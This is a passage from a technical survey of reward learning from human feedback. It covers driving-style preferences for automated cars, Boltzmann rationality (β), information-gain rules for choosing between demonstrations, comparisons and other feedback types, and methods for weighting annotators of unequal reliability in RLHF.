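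| Errors in judgement | The preference changes with the question or the length of the ride | Ask again after a month of riding at each distance |

Lack of skill may explain why people disliked replays of their own steering, but it is a weak explanation for how closely they followed the car ahead, since leaving more room is easy.

The motorway study came closest to testing habit, by asking people to demonstrate the style they wanted. Their driving hardly changed. This could mean that the habit was strong, that they already drove the way they wanted to ride, or that they couldn't imagine a passenger's view while driving.

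The evidence for a mistaken self-image is stronger, because most people in two studies did not clearly recognise their own driving. But in Vasile and colleagues' study, drivers' descriptions of themselves as calm or sporty agreed fairly well with the measurements. People may know how they compare with other drivers without recognising a recording of themselves.

Moving from driver to passenger could change the reward function itself, since a passenger doesn't know in advance when the driver will brake. Participants in Vasile and colleagues' study rated their own driving as sportier from a co-driver's point of view (2.90 out of 5) than from their own (2.62). If the role explains the difference, the person has one reward function for driving and another for riding. The demonstration and the stated preference would then both be correct, and the error would be in modeling them with a single reward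 function.

Judgements can also go wrong when people can't perceive the difference between the options. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether it should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Presentation can matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) asked people to choose between examples of self-driving cars and avoided labels such as "first" and "left" so that the order would not bias them.

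Unfamiliarity with automated cars could consistently bias people towards caution, which random mistakes would not do. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may accept more aggressive styles as they come to trust the technology, but a study in which people ride only once can't test this.

Several causes can operate together, so an experiment should vary more than one. For example, researchers could show half the drivers their measured following distances, then give half of each group a brake pedal when they ride as passengers. If the measurements change how people drive and the pedal changes what they prefer as passengers, both a mistaken self-image and the change from driver to passenger contribute to the difference.

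### Why a lower β does not repair a consistent shift

Suppose the driver always stays 20 metres behind the car in front, 10 metres closer than they want an automated car to be. The learner assumes that a following distance g earns

R(g) = −((g − m) / 10)²

where m is the preferred distance. If the learner starts with no opinion about m, the Boltzmann rule gives a bell curve centred on 20 metres. For n demonstrations, its standard deviation is √(50 / (β · n)).

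The last column adds comparisons that correctly put m at 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Assumed β | Number of demonstrations | Estimate from demonstrations | Standard deviation | Estimate with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 m | 1 m | 22 m |
| 0.01 | 50 | 20 m | 10 m | 29.6 m |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 20 m | 1 m | 22 m |

Lowering β makes the learner less certain but doesn't move its estimate from 20 metres. The true preference remains plausible after 50 demonstrations, but after 5,000 the learner is as confident in the wrong answer as before. When the learner also has comparisons, a low β helps only by making it almost ignore the demonstrations, including what they show correctly, such as how gently the driver likes to brake.

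Adding 10 metres to the demonstrated distance would correct this driver's bias. But the learner can't infer the size of the correction from demonstrations alone, and the driving studies suggest that its size and even its direction vary between people and tasks.

### Which source should have authority

Basu and colleagues favour people's judgements over their demonstrations, because people "can drive like they do, not like they want to be driven". An automated car's reward function should score rides, which people judge directly when they compare them. A demonstration shows how a person drives, including their bad habits and mistakes. People can also reasonably want something better than what they do. For example, someone who asks for avocado toast but usually eats cake may want help to change.

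But judging a ride is different from describing one's own driving. If Basu and colleagues had asked their students whether the car should drive like them, many might have said yes. A car that then copied their actual driving would often have driven in a style they liked less.

Defenders of behaviour can reply that people don't have to live with the preferences they state. Keeping a longer distance can take more time and let other cars cut in, and drivers decide every day whether to accept that. Basu and colleagues' students judged each style from rides of about four minutes or less, in a simulator with no real pressure to arrive on time. People may also say they prefer caution because it sounds responsible, and Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can lean towards socially desirable answers. When Vasile and colleagues asked participants to demonstrate what they wanted,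 the participants drove much as they had before.

However, behaviour reveals what people want only if we know what they believe. A driver who follows at 20 metres, believing it is 30, is trying to keep 30. Stated preferences and behaviour also overlap. Shah and colleagues' participants chose cautious settings and then experienced the results, which is a form of behaviour. A stronger test would let people set the following distance on their daily commute, where caution could make them late.

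A third view treats both demonstrations and judgements as fallible evidence of what the person would choose with enough experience and accurate information. This view explains why we can discount both a crash caused by misjudging gravity and a stated preference between two speeds that nobody can tell apart. People also revise both kinds of evidence. A driver who sees the measurements may leave more room, and a passenger who keeps arriving late may accept less room.

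Nobody can observe this ideal choice, so a designer could present their own opinion as what the user "really" wants. The designer can reduce that risk by defining the choice as something observable. One example is the setting a person keeps after a month of riding, once they have seen their own measurements and had the chance to change the setting. Even then, the setting reflects only their preferences as a passenger.

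For the driver in the example, a learner that treats judgements as authoritative should choose 30 metres, and one that treats behaviour as authoritative should choose 20. A learner that treats both as fallible should keep both possibilities open and let the driver try each distance. A learner that multiplies two equally confident likelihoods would choose 25 metres, but none of these views supports choosing that distance just because it is halfway.

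People's judgements after realistic rides are a better guide than their driving to how cautious an automated car should be, because those judgements concern the experience they will have as passengers. Demonstrations can still show which lanes a person uses or how they handle a junction. Behaviour is stronger evidence of preference when the person's role stays the same, as when someone adjusts the settings of a car they are already riding in.

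Some designers still assume that people want a car to drive much as they do themselves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *STAGE*, so they use preference learning to identify the user's driving style as a single number. A learner could instead set that number from comparisons the user makes as a passenger.

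## Choosing which type of feedback to ask for next

When a driver's demonstrations seem unreliable, a learner can ask the driver to compare rides instead. In DemPref, the robot chose its own comparison questions, but the designer decided that demonstrations came first. A robot can also choose the type of feedback itself, by estimating how much it would learn from each.

### Information gain

A robot's uncertainty about the reward is the *entropy* of its belief, measured in bits:

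H(b) = −Σ b(r) · log₂ b(r)

Here b(r) is the belief in reward function r. Even odds between rewards A and B give 1 bit of uncertainty, a belief of 88% in one of them gives 0.53 bits, and certainty gives 0. The *information gain* of a question q is the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce this uncertainty:

I(q) = H(b) − Σ P(c | q) · H(b after answer c)

The sum runs over the possible answers c because the robot doesn't know in advance which one it will get. It computes the probability of each answer, P(c | q), by averaging the choice model over its current belief.

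Jeon and colleagues proposed asking for the feedback type with the highest information gain, and noted that a designer can include the cost of each type. In its simplest form, the rule is the same as DemPref's, but it covers every feedback type:

next question = argmax over q of [I(q) − cost(q)]

The cost is the number of bits the designer would give up to spare the person the effort of answering. The rule is *greedy*, meaning it considers only the next question.

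For the delivery robot, with even odds and β = 1, three possible requests have these gains:

| Request | Information gain |
|---|---|
| "X or Z?" | 0.47 bits |
| "Show me a route" | 0.36 bits |
| "X or Y?" | 0.16 bits |

Either answer to "X or Z?" leaves the robot 88% confident in one of the two rewards, a gain of 0.47 bits. A demonstration of X or Z is just as informative, but there is a 24% chance that the owner demonstrates Y, which is equally likely under A and B and so gives no information. The expected gain from a demonstration is therefore only 76% of 0.47 bits, or about 0.36 bits. This is still more than the expected gain from "X or Y?", so the robot has to find the best question of each type before it compares the types.

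Information gain also equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward. *Asking Easy Questions* describes this as a trade-off between robot and human uncertainty. For "X or Z?", the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If two trips are almost identical, the robot can't predict the answer, but the owner can't tell the trips apart either, so the gain is close to zero.

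### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

A demonstration can be more informative when there are more candidate rewards. Suppose the owner either likes or dislikes each of hills, shops and parks. This gives eight equally likely reward functions, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Eight routes cover every combination of hills, shops and parks, and a route earns a point for each preference it matches and loses one for each it doesn't. Every reward function then has a different best route, so one demonstration from an error-free owner identifies the reward and yields all 3 bits. A comparison has two possible answers, so it can yield at most 1 bit. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) says the questions should be chosen carefully because each comparison gives little information.

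Demonstrations can also stop providing new information. In the earlier example with six possible orders of the routes, an error-free demonstration of X provides 1.58 of the 2.58 bits, but a second one adds nothing. The remaining bit has to come from comparing Y with Z.

Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares. The reward depended on three colour values, and the simulated person never made mistakes. The robot asked 10 questions, choosing among 10 start-goal pairs in each of four grids. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions and measured regret in four other grids.

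Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions at first, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but ended with a more precise estimate. A robot that could choose between the two reached lower regret than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than with comparisons alone. It chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. Jeon and colleagues took this as support for systems that fix that order in advance.

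The experiment scored feedback by the size of the remaining set of reward functions instead of in bits. It scored a demonstration by the average size of the set it would leave, but a comparison by the worst case. A comparison that would leave either 60% or 40% of the reward functions therefore counted as leaving 60%, although the average is 52%. This favoured demonstrations, so the robot may have switched to comparisons later than it should have.

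### When people are noisy

Ghosal and colleagues found that the best type also depends on β. In their simulations, demonstrations yielded the most information when people were highly rational, but comparisons yielded more than demonstrations when people made many mistakes. This was true even when β was the same for every feedback type.

They explain it with a small example in which many of the choices reveal little. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of these, but a comparison can leave them out. The same happens with the delivery robot if the town has 24 more routes that are worth 0 under all eight reward functions. The best comparison is between two opposite routes, such as one that seeks out hills, shops and parks and one that avoids all three.

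| β for both types | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 1 | 0.78 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 3 | 2.92 bits | 0.98 bits |

At β = 0.25, the owner demonstrates one of the 24 uninformative routes 73% of the time. But the comparison may concern something this owner doesn't care about. In Ghosal and colleagues' example, that becomes more likely as the number of things the owner might care about grows, which favours demonstrations.

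A wrong β can therefore lead the robot to ask for the wrong type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues separated this effect from the harm of misinterpreting the answers by giving some learners the correct β only for choosing questions and others the correct β only for interpreting answers. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default was 1 for all three. The β used for choosing questions mattered more in this test, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were.

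In another test, the default β was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The learner still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but it gave them too much weight. Here the β used to interpret the answers mattered more than the β used to choose the questions. Guessing β low protects a learner from overconfidence, but the first of these tests shows that it doesn't ensure good questions.

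They deliberately made demonstrations difficult in their study with seven people. Participants steered an agent that moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if they didn't react. They had unlimited time for comparisons. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five assigned reward functions. When the learner could choose from both types, fitting β to the person's other feedback gave significantly better results than the default of 1 (p = 0.0001). Fitting also helped with demonstrations alone (p = 0.02) but not with comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

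Participants gave all 25 demonstrations first and all 25 comparisons afterwards, so they never had to switch between types at the learner's request. The learner apparently selected from their recorded answers. The study compared two ways of setting β, so it doesn't show whether choosing the type of feedback works better than a fixed order.

### INQUIRE

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) extended the choice to four types: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no ratings. The system finds the most informative question of each type from the robot's current position, then divides each question's information gain by the logarithm of its cost. The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating.

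Because of the logarithm, large differences in cost have little effect on the choice. A demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison but needs only 1.3 times the information gain to be chosen. The choice also depends on the units used for cost. If the designer doubled every cost, a demonstration would need only 1.23 times the gain.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system with a simulated perfect teacher and a β of 20 for every type of feedback. The four tasks were estimating a set of weights directly, controlling a simple physical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. Without costs, the system asked for one demonstration and then almost only comparisons in the three tasks that allowed demonstrations. In the other task, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons. With costs included, it asked for a wider mix of feedback,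 including more yes-or-no ratings.

Over 20 questions, INQUIRE learned better on average than robots that used only one type of feedback, and better than DemPref with three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same position, because repeated demonstrations are then nearly identical.

These results are weaker evidence for choosing the type of feedback than they seem. DemPref selected comparisons with its older rule, so part of INQUIRE's lead may come from better questions. INQUIRE's queries were mostly one demonstration followed by comparisons, so a fixed schedule with the same question selection would probably have done almost as well in those tasks. Choosing the type matters more when some types take more time or effort to give than others.

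### People who may not answer

A question yields nothing if the person ignores it. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include this possibility in a system that learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. People can approve or correct actions, choose the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe one. In one task, the system could also use recordings of where people looked. It scores each format f by

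ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / n(f))

ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, which represents their preferences, and C is the cost in time or mental effort. V measures the gap between the labels people have given and those the trained model predicts. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of answers received in that format.

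The paper calls V the information gain and describes the system as maximising it, but the printed formula divides by V. The formula therefore favours formats whose feedback the model already fits well, rather than those expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

The system also chooses which situations to ask about. It groups similar ones, such as squares with a vase on a carpet, and asks more questions about groups in which recent feedback contradicted its predictions.

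In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included Ghosal and colleagues' method of selecting feedback. Avoiding harm sometimes meant taking a longer route. In a city where the robot could damage grass, its trips had an average cost of 49.2, compared with 40.1 for Ghosal and colleagues' method and 51.4 for a robot that knew the true penalties. The standard error for the new method was 13.7, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

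No fixed order of formats was best in every task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing task, but after them in the vase task. This supports choosing the format during learning, but the robot knew each simulated person's exact chance of answering. That chance also stayed constant, whereas a real person may get tired of one kind of request.

### Problems with the greedy rule

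A greedy robot can miss a series of questions that would teach it as much in less time. In the earlier example with eight reward functions and an error-free owner, suppose a demonstration takes a minute, a comparison takes ten seconds, and each minute subtracts 1 bit from a question's value. A demonstration is worth 3 − 1 = 2 bits and a comparison 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, so the robot asks for the demonstration. But three comparisons, one each about hills, shops and parks, would also identify the reward. They would take half a minute and be worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits.

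Dividing the gain by the time would solve this problem, since comparisons yield 6 bits a minute and demonstrations 3. But it would not help when two questions are useful only together. Suppose the owner rates trips from 1 to 10, but the robot doesn't know whether 1 means best or worst. The robot would learn nothing about A and B from a rating of route X alone, or from a rating of a trip into the fountain alone, which would only show which end of the scale is good. If the owner makes no errors, the two ratings together would distinguish A from B and yield 1 bit. A greedy robot would instead ask "X or Z?" twice, which yields less than 0.7 bits at β = 1.

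One argument for the greedy rule is that the robot chooses again after every answer, so it can recover from a poor choice. Planning ahead also takes much more computation. With 100 possible questions and two answers to each, looking one question further ahead means evaluating about 20,000 combinations instead of 100. That is feasible in a small problem, but each further step multiplies the number by 200.

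Some information is also irrelevant to the task. If the robot already knows that X is the best route, asking about Y and Z may yield a full bit of information without changing what the robot does, at least while the square is open. If the designer knows how the robot will use the reward, the robot could instead ask the question that most reduces Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case loss.

An overestimated β is harder to correct by choosing better questions. In the town with 24 extra routes, a robot that assumes β = 3 expects 2.92 bits from a demonstration. If the true value is 0.25, the robot would get only 0.04 bits even if it interpreted the demonstration with the correct β, and by assuming 3 it also gives the demonstration far too much weight. The usual remedy is to calibrate β for each type of feedback before choosing between them, and Fitzgerald and colleagues likewise suggest separate values.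 The same formulas could help a robot choose whom to ask when people differ in reliability.

Answering questions also takes effort, which a count of bits doesn't measure. *Here's What I've Learned* argues that people may find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. Switching between feedback types could make this worse, because the person has to learn several controls and remember which one to use. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the time and mental effort of answering.

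### Tests with people and language models

Hagenow and Shah (2025) offer some evidence that switching between types of feedback can be manageable. In *REALM*, a robot arm chooses between working alone, asking a person to pick one of two paths, asking for corrections and handing over control. It predicts how uncertain its next movements would remain after each kind of help, then applies a penalty for the effort required. Picking a path is enough when the possible movements form two clear paths, but the person needs to take over when they spread in every direction.

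Ten people helped the arm pick up a part, fit it into a holder and put it in the correct bin. Lights on the gripper showed which kind of help it was requesting. Compared with a robot that always handed over full control when uncertain, REALM needed significantly less time and input. Seven participants preferred it, while some of the others liked having only one way to help. Workload did not increase significantly, although a study with ten people could easily miss a moderate increase. The researchers tuned the penalties by hand. The study supports letting a robot choose which type of help to ask for. It doesn't show that this teaches the robot more about what people want, because REALM doesn't learn a reward.

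Other recent studies with real users adapt the questions but keep to one type of feedback. In Merker and colleagues' study, the robot asked for ten comparisons, updating its belief after each answer and using it to choose the next comparison. *CRED* (2026) tested another way of choosing comparisons in a study of 25 people, who rated its questions 6.0 out of 7 for ease, compared with 4.5 and 5.0 for two alternatives.

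Two methods that ask the same number of questions can require different amounts of effort. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore compared two interfaces by giving ten experts 21 minutes with each. The interface for comparing groups of trajectories led to a better policy than the one for comparing pairs in seven of ten sessions, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. For some people, the effort of answering may matter more than any difference in how many bits of information the answers provide. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies how people with paralysis can tell a robot how fast to move and how far away to stay, using speech, text or another accessible method.

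Developers of language models also have to choose between types of feedback when they pay for data. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed annotation budget between written examples and comparisons for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This split applies to the whole dataset and doesn't change after each answer.

A feedback type that needs fewer examples can still cost more overall. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-generated preference data at equal cost. Synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget tested. The study compares sources of one feedback type, but a developer choosing between types would also need to compare them at equal cost.

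None of these studies has a learner choose between demonstrations, comparisons and other types of feedback while a real person teaches it a reward. A direct test would give people the same number of minutes with a learner that chooses the type of feedback and with one that follows a fixed schedule of one demonstration, then well-chosen comparisons. The researchers would need to measure how long each type takes and how tiring it is, rather than assign those values themselves, and include the time people lose when they switch between types.

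## Several teachers of unequal expertise and reliability

The rationality coefficient β can differ between people as well as between feedback types. Language-model developers collect comparisons from many annotators, but the standard loss treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23–37% of the time.

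### One β for each person

The joint likelihood already allows a separate β for each piece of feedback, so the learner only has to use the β of the teacher who gave it.

Suppose four people share the delivery robot and want the same thing from it. One has a β of 2 and says that route X beats route Y. The other three have a β of 0.5 and say the reverse. X is worth one point more than Y under reward A and one point less under reward B, so each answer moves the log-odds of A over B by that person's β:

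2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5

The odds favour A by e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so the robot's belief in A is 62%. A majority vote would choose B. A learner that gave everyone a β of 1 would also favour B, and its belief in A would be only 12%. But if the first person's β were 1.4 instead of 2, the other three people's answers would make B slightly more likely, so the learner needs good estimates of reliability.

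Ratings need a different adjustment, because two equally careful people may use a scale differently. *PEBS* (2026) notes that a reward model fitted to pooled scores from 0 to 100 describes an average rater who matches none of the real ones. It gives each rater a separate shift and stretch of the scale, then pulls these corrections towards the group's average. Such methods usually pull most strongly for people who have given few ratings.

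### Estimating reliability from agreement

If nobody knows the right answers, a learner can estimate reliability from how often people agree. Suppose three people answer the same two-option questions and make their mistakes independently. If person i is right with probability aᵢ, let uᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

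agreement between i and j = (1 + uᵢ · uⱼ) / 2

Three people form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. If the first agrees with the second 66% of the time and with the third 58%, and the second and third agree 54% of the time, the products of their u values are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then

u₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

so the first person is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% and 60% for the others. The equations also hold if all three signs are reversed, so the designer has to assume that most people do better than chance.

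Estimating β from accuracy requires care because people make fewer mistakes on easy questions. Freedman and colleagues prove that if everyone compares the same pair of items, the log-odds of choosing the better one put their β values on a common scale. They tested this with two simulated teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1, and found a mean squared error of 0.061. They call this accurate, but it means a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better teacher is set to 1. The method also requires each person to judge the same pair many times, and a real person would remember their earlier answer.

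Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose the second and third people are right only 60% of the time but learned from the same misleading guide, so they always agree with each other. Each agrees 58% of the time with the expert, who is right 90% of the time. The formula then estimates the pair's accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 58%.

Estimates of reliability also fail when people have answered too few of the same questions. With only two people, the rate at which they agree gives one equation for two unknown reliabilities. If each question goes to only one person, there is no agreement to measure.

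### Learning expertise while training a language model

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) found a way to work with one label per question in *REALM*, a fine-tuning method unrelated to the robot-arm system of the same name. They use the language model's own predictions as the common reference. The probability that annotator i gives label y is

P(y) = bᵢ · (model's probability of y) + (1 − bᵢ) / K

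where K is the number of options and bᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's expertise. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together. If the model can't reconcile an annotator's labels with the rest of the data, that annotator's value falls and their labels have less influence.

The tests used real labels from crowd workers. In spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, a model with 250 million parameters trained with REALM reached 92.4% accuracy with one label per comment, compared with 84.7% for standard training. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 91.6% for a method that estimates reliability from agreement before training. REALM did best in all 12 tests on three datasets with uneven annotators, but made almost no difference on a fourth, where trained raters were about equally good. The training pools were filled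 with the most and least accurate annotators, so the gains in an ordinary pool may be smaller.

In all 15 tests with simulated annotators, the method ranked the annotators correctly by expertise. For annotators who were right 90% of the time, it estimated expertise values between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with three or more options. But on a two-option task, it estimated a value of 0.28 for the only reliable annotator in one pool.

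With two options, the labels barely distinguish a careful annotator facing unclear questions from a careless one facing clear questions. For example, a label that appears 75% of the time fits a careful annotator (b = 1) if the model gives it a probability of 75%, but it also fits an annotator who guesses half the time (b = 0.5) if the model is certain of it. More options make the two easier to tell apart, because guesses spread evenly over all the wrong answers, while real uncertainty usually involves only some of them.

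The simulations also exaggerate the benefit on this task. The worst annotators were right only 10% of the time, although the paper describes them as near-random and guessing would be right half the time. Two of the three annotators in the hardest pool therefore gave mostly reversed answers, and standard training with the largest model scored 26%, far below chance, while REALM scored 76%. This 50-point gap is weak evidence of how much REALM would help when annotators are merely careless.

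### Reliability-weighted preference training

REALM learns from labels, while *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of agreement to comparisons, with several people judging each pair of answers. The method starts with a guess at each annotator's reliability and estimates whether the true preference is for the first answer, the second or neither. It then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they match these estimates, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

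The method drops pairs that it judges to be ties and weights the others by how strongly reliable annotators agree:

weight = ½ · (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H is the entropy, in bits, of the reliability-weighted vote. If five equally reliable people split three to two on a pair, the pair gets a weight of 0.51. A pair with a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,461 pairs judged by 227 annotators. On a test of difficult requests, its win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model was 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimisation and 46.6% with the new method. Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about gave 45.2%, so some of the gain may come from dropping unclear cases. Using the agreement weights without the reliability estimates gave 42.5%. With a different base model, the new method scored 77.1% on this test, compared with 78.2% for ordinary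 training.

Some annotators with very low reliability scores had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. A second dataset had no annotator identities, so the researchers treated each judgement's position in the record as a separate annotator. The method still improved most results on that dataset, but its reliability scores there can't be used to tell which people were reliable.

### When a less reliable teacher is more informative

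A learner that knows each person's β can also choose whom to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume that all the teachers share one linear reward function. At each step, their learner

1. draws two items at random,
2. calculates, for each teacher, how far its belief would be from the truth on average after that teacher's answer, and
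3. asks the teacher with the smallest expected error, then updates its belief.

They prove that with unlimited random questions the belief converges on the true reward weights, as long as every β is positive and finite.

A less reliable teacher can be the better choice, because how often a Boltzmann teacher makes mistakes indicates the size of the gap in value between two options. The table shows the information gained by asking whether X beats Y when two possible gaps are equally likely beforehand.

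| Possible gaps between X and Y | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.04 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.94 bits |
| +1 or +3 | 0.03 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.003 bits |

The most reliable teacher is by far the best at showing the robot which route is better. But if the robot already knows which route is better, the less reliable teachers can teach it more about how much better that route is.

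Barnett and colleagues tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Across 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than either always asking the most rational teacher or picking one at random. It asked highly rational teachers first, then less rational ones as its belief narrowed.

The advantage disappears if people make mistakes as often on large gaps as on small ones, for example because they lose concentration. The test also drew its questions at random. A learner that can design questions could instead ask a reliable teacher to compare X with Y plus a payment, then vary the payment until the answer changes.

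### Deciding when to ask and when to act

Barnett and colleagues' learner only asks questions, and every teacher costs the same to ask. In Freedman and colleagues' *Hidden Utility Bandit* model, teachers' costs can differ, and the learner does useful work as well as asking questions. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. In this version, the payoffs stay hidden even after the choice, so the learner has to ask teachers what the results are worth.

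In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Each conference has a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers, worth 8, 5 and 1 respectively. The system sees which type of paper the student gets but not its value. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors' β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The only drawback of asking is that the system makes no recommendation that day.

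The system keeps a belief about the values and the mix at each conference. Before each action, it simulates many possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total value, giving later rewards less weight. Unlike a greedy learner, it can choose a question that will become useful only after several more steps.

Across 20 such tasks, this method earned the most value and learned the paper values most accurately. A version that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to find the best conference. The other baselines asked questions for a fixed period and then committed to one conference, but they learned only from the professor with a β of 0.01, so their disadvantage was partly due to a poor teacher. None of them always asked the best professor, which would have been a harder test.

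Freedman and colleagues argue that the almost random professor can sometimes be the most informative, because the best conference depends on how much more application papers are worth than benchmark papers. This is right in principle. However, this professor prefers the application paper 50.75% of the time if the gap in value is three points and 50.25% of the time if it is one point. Telling these two rates apart would take about 40,000 answers, but each test lasted only 1,000 steps.

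The same model can describe instruments instead of people. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey and two laboratory tests of increasing accuracy and cost. The planning method identified the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at random without testing anyone earned slightly more value during the trial but gave no information about which vaccine worked.

### Expertise that varies by subject

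All these methods become less reliable if a person's β depends on the question. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of medical comparisons and 55% of legal ones, and the two options in each comparison differ by one point of reward. The correct β is 2.9 for medicine and 0.2 for law. A learner that pools equal numbers of both would estimate 75% accuracy and set β to 1.1. It would then give the doctor's medical answers less than half the correct weight and the legal answers more than five times the correct weight. If the doctor disagreed about law with someone who is right on 65% of legal questions, the learner would give the doctor's answer more weight.

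Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which β depends on the type of context or the annotator's characteristics. One version of REALM estimates a separate expertise value for each annotator in each subject. In a simulation where each of three annotators was reliable on only one of three subjects, this version raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%. But it has fewer answers from which to estimate each value.

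In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether reliability is a trait of the person. About 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. For each person and topic, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of this inconsistency. In their statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 11% of the remaining variance and differences between topics for about 51%.

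A developer therefore can't use a questionnaire to identify inconsistent annotators in advance. A learner can estimate annotators' reliability from their ratings, but one number per person would miss most of the variation. However, the consistency measure compares ratings of different requests on the same topic, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can look inconsistent.

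Repeated items provide clearer evidence. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such cases to people having no real preference about the content, but β can represent this lack of preference only as noise.

Removing inconsistent annotators changes both the amount of noise and the verdicts themselves. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the others reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A developer who filters this way is also choosing a stricter standard of harm.

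### Error or a difference in values

A reliability model can't distinguish a mistaken person from one who wants something else. Suppose three of the people who share the delivery robot want speed and the fourth wants distance from people. Each answers in line with their own wishes 90% of the time. On questions where the two goals conflict, the fourth person agrees with each of the others only 18% of the time, and the agreement formula gives the fourth person an accuracy of 10%. A learner that doesn't allow a negative β ignores the fourth person's answers, while one that does reverses them and counts every request for route Z as evidence that the household wants speed.

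Asking the same question again can help, since someone who gives the same answer each time probably isn't guessing. But consistent disagreement between annotators doesn't prove that their values differ. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each group answers consistently, and the remedy is to ask a clearer question.

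Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether a developer may treat disagreement as error depends on the annotators' role. They may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide, as representatives of the public. The table applies these distinctions to Coyne's examples.

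| Question | Role of annotators | Is dissent an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Usually |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgement | Yes, if it departs from what the designers want |
| Is it offensive to repeat an offensive word from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | No, the split is part of the answer |
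| Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | No, dissenters have a say too |

The InstructGPT team openly used annotators to extend its own preferences, so screening applicants by how often they agreed with the researchers made sense. The same screening would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public. Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each kind of question, because a single set of annotations about "harmlessness" can mix facts, community standards and political choices. Even on factual questions about harm, a minority may notice a danger that others have never faced.

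Choosing which teachers to ask can also underrepresent a minority. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a learner that looks for reliable teachers could consult some groups less often. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the learner queries teachers.

The alternative is to learn several reward functions. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models, called experts, on crowdsourced comparisons of robot behaviour. A separate network takes each trajectory as input and sets how much each expert contributes to its score. A penalty keeps the network from relying on only one expert. Policies trained on these rewards had the best average score in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task.

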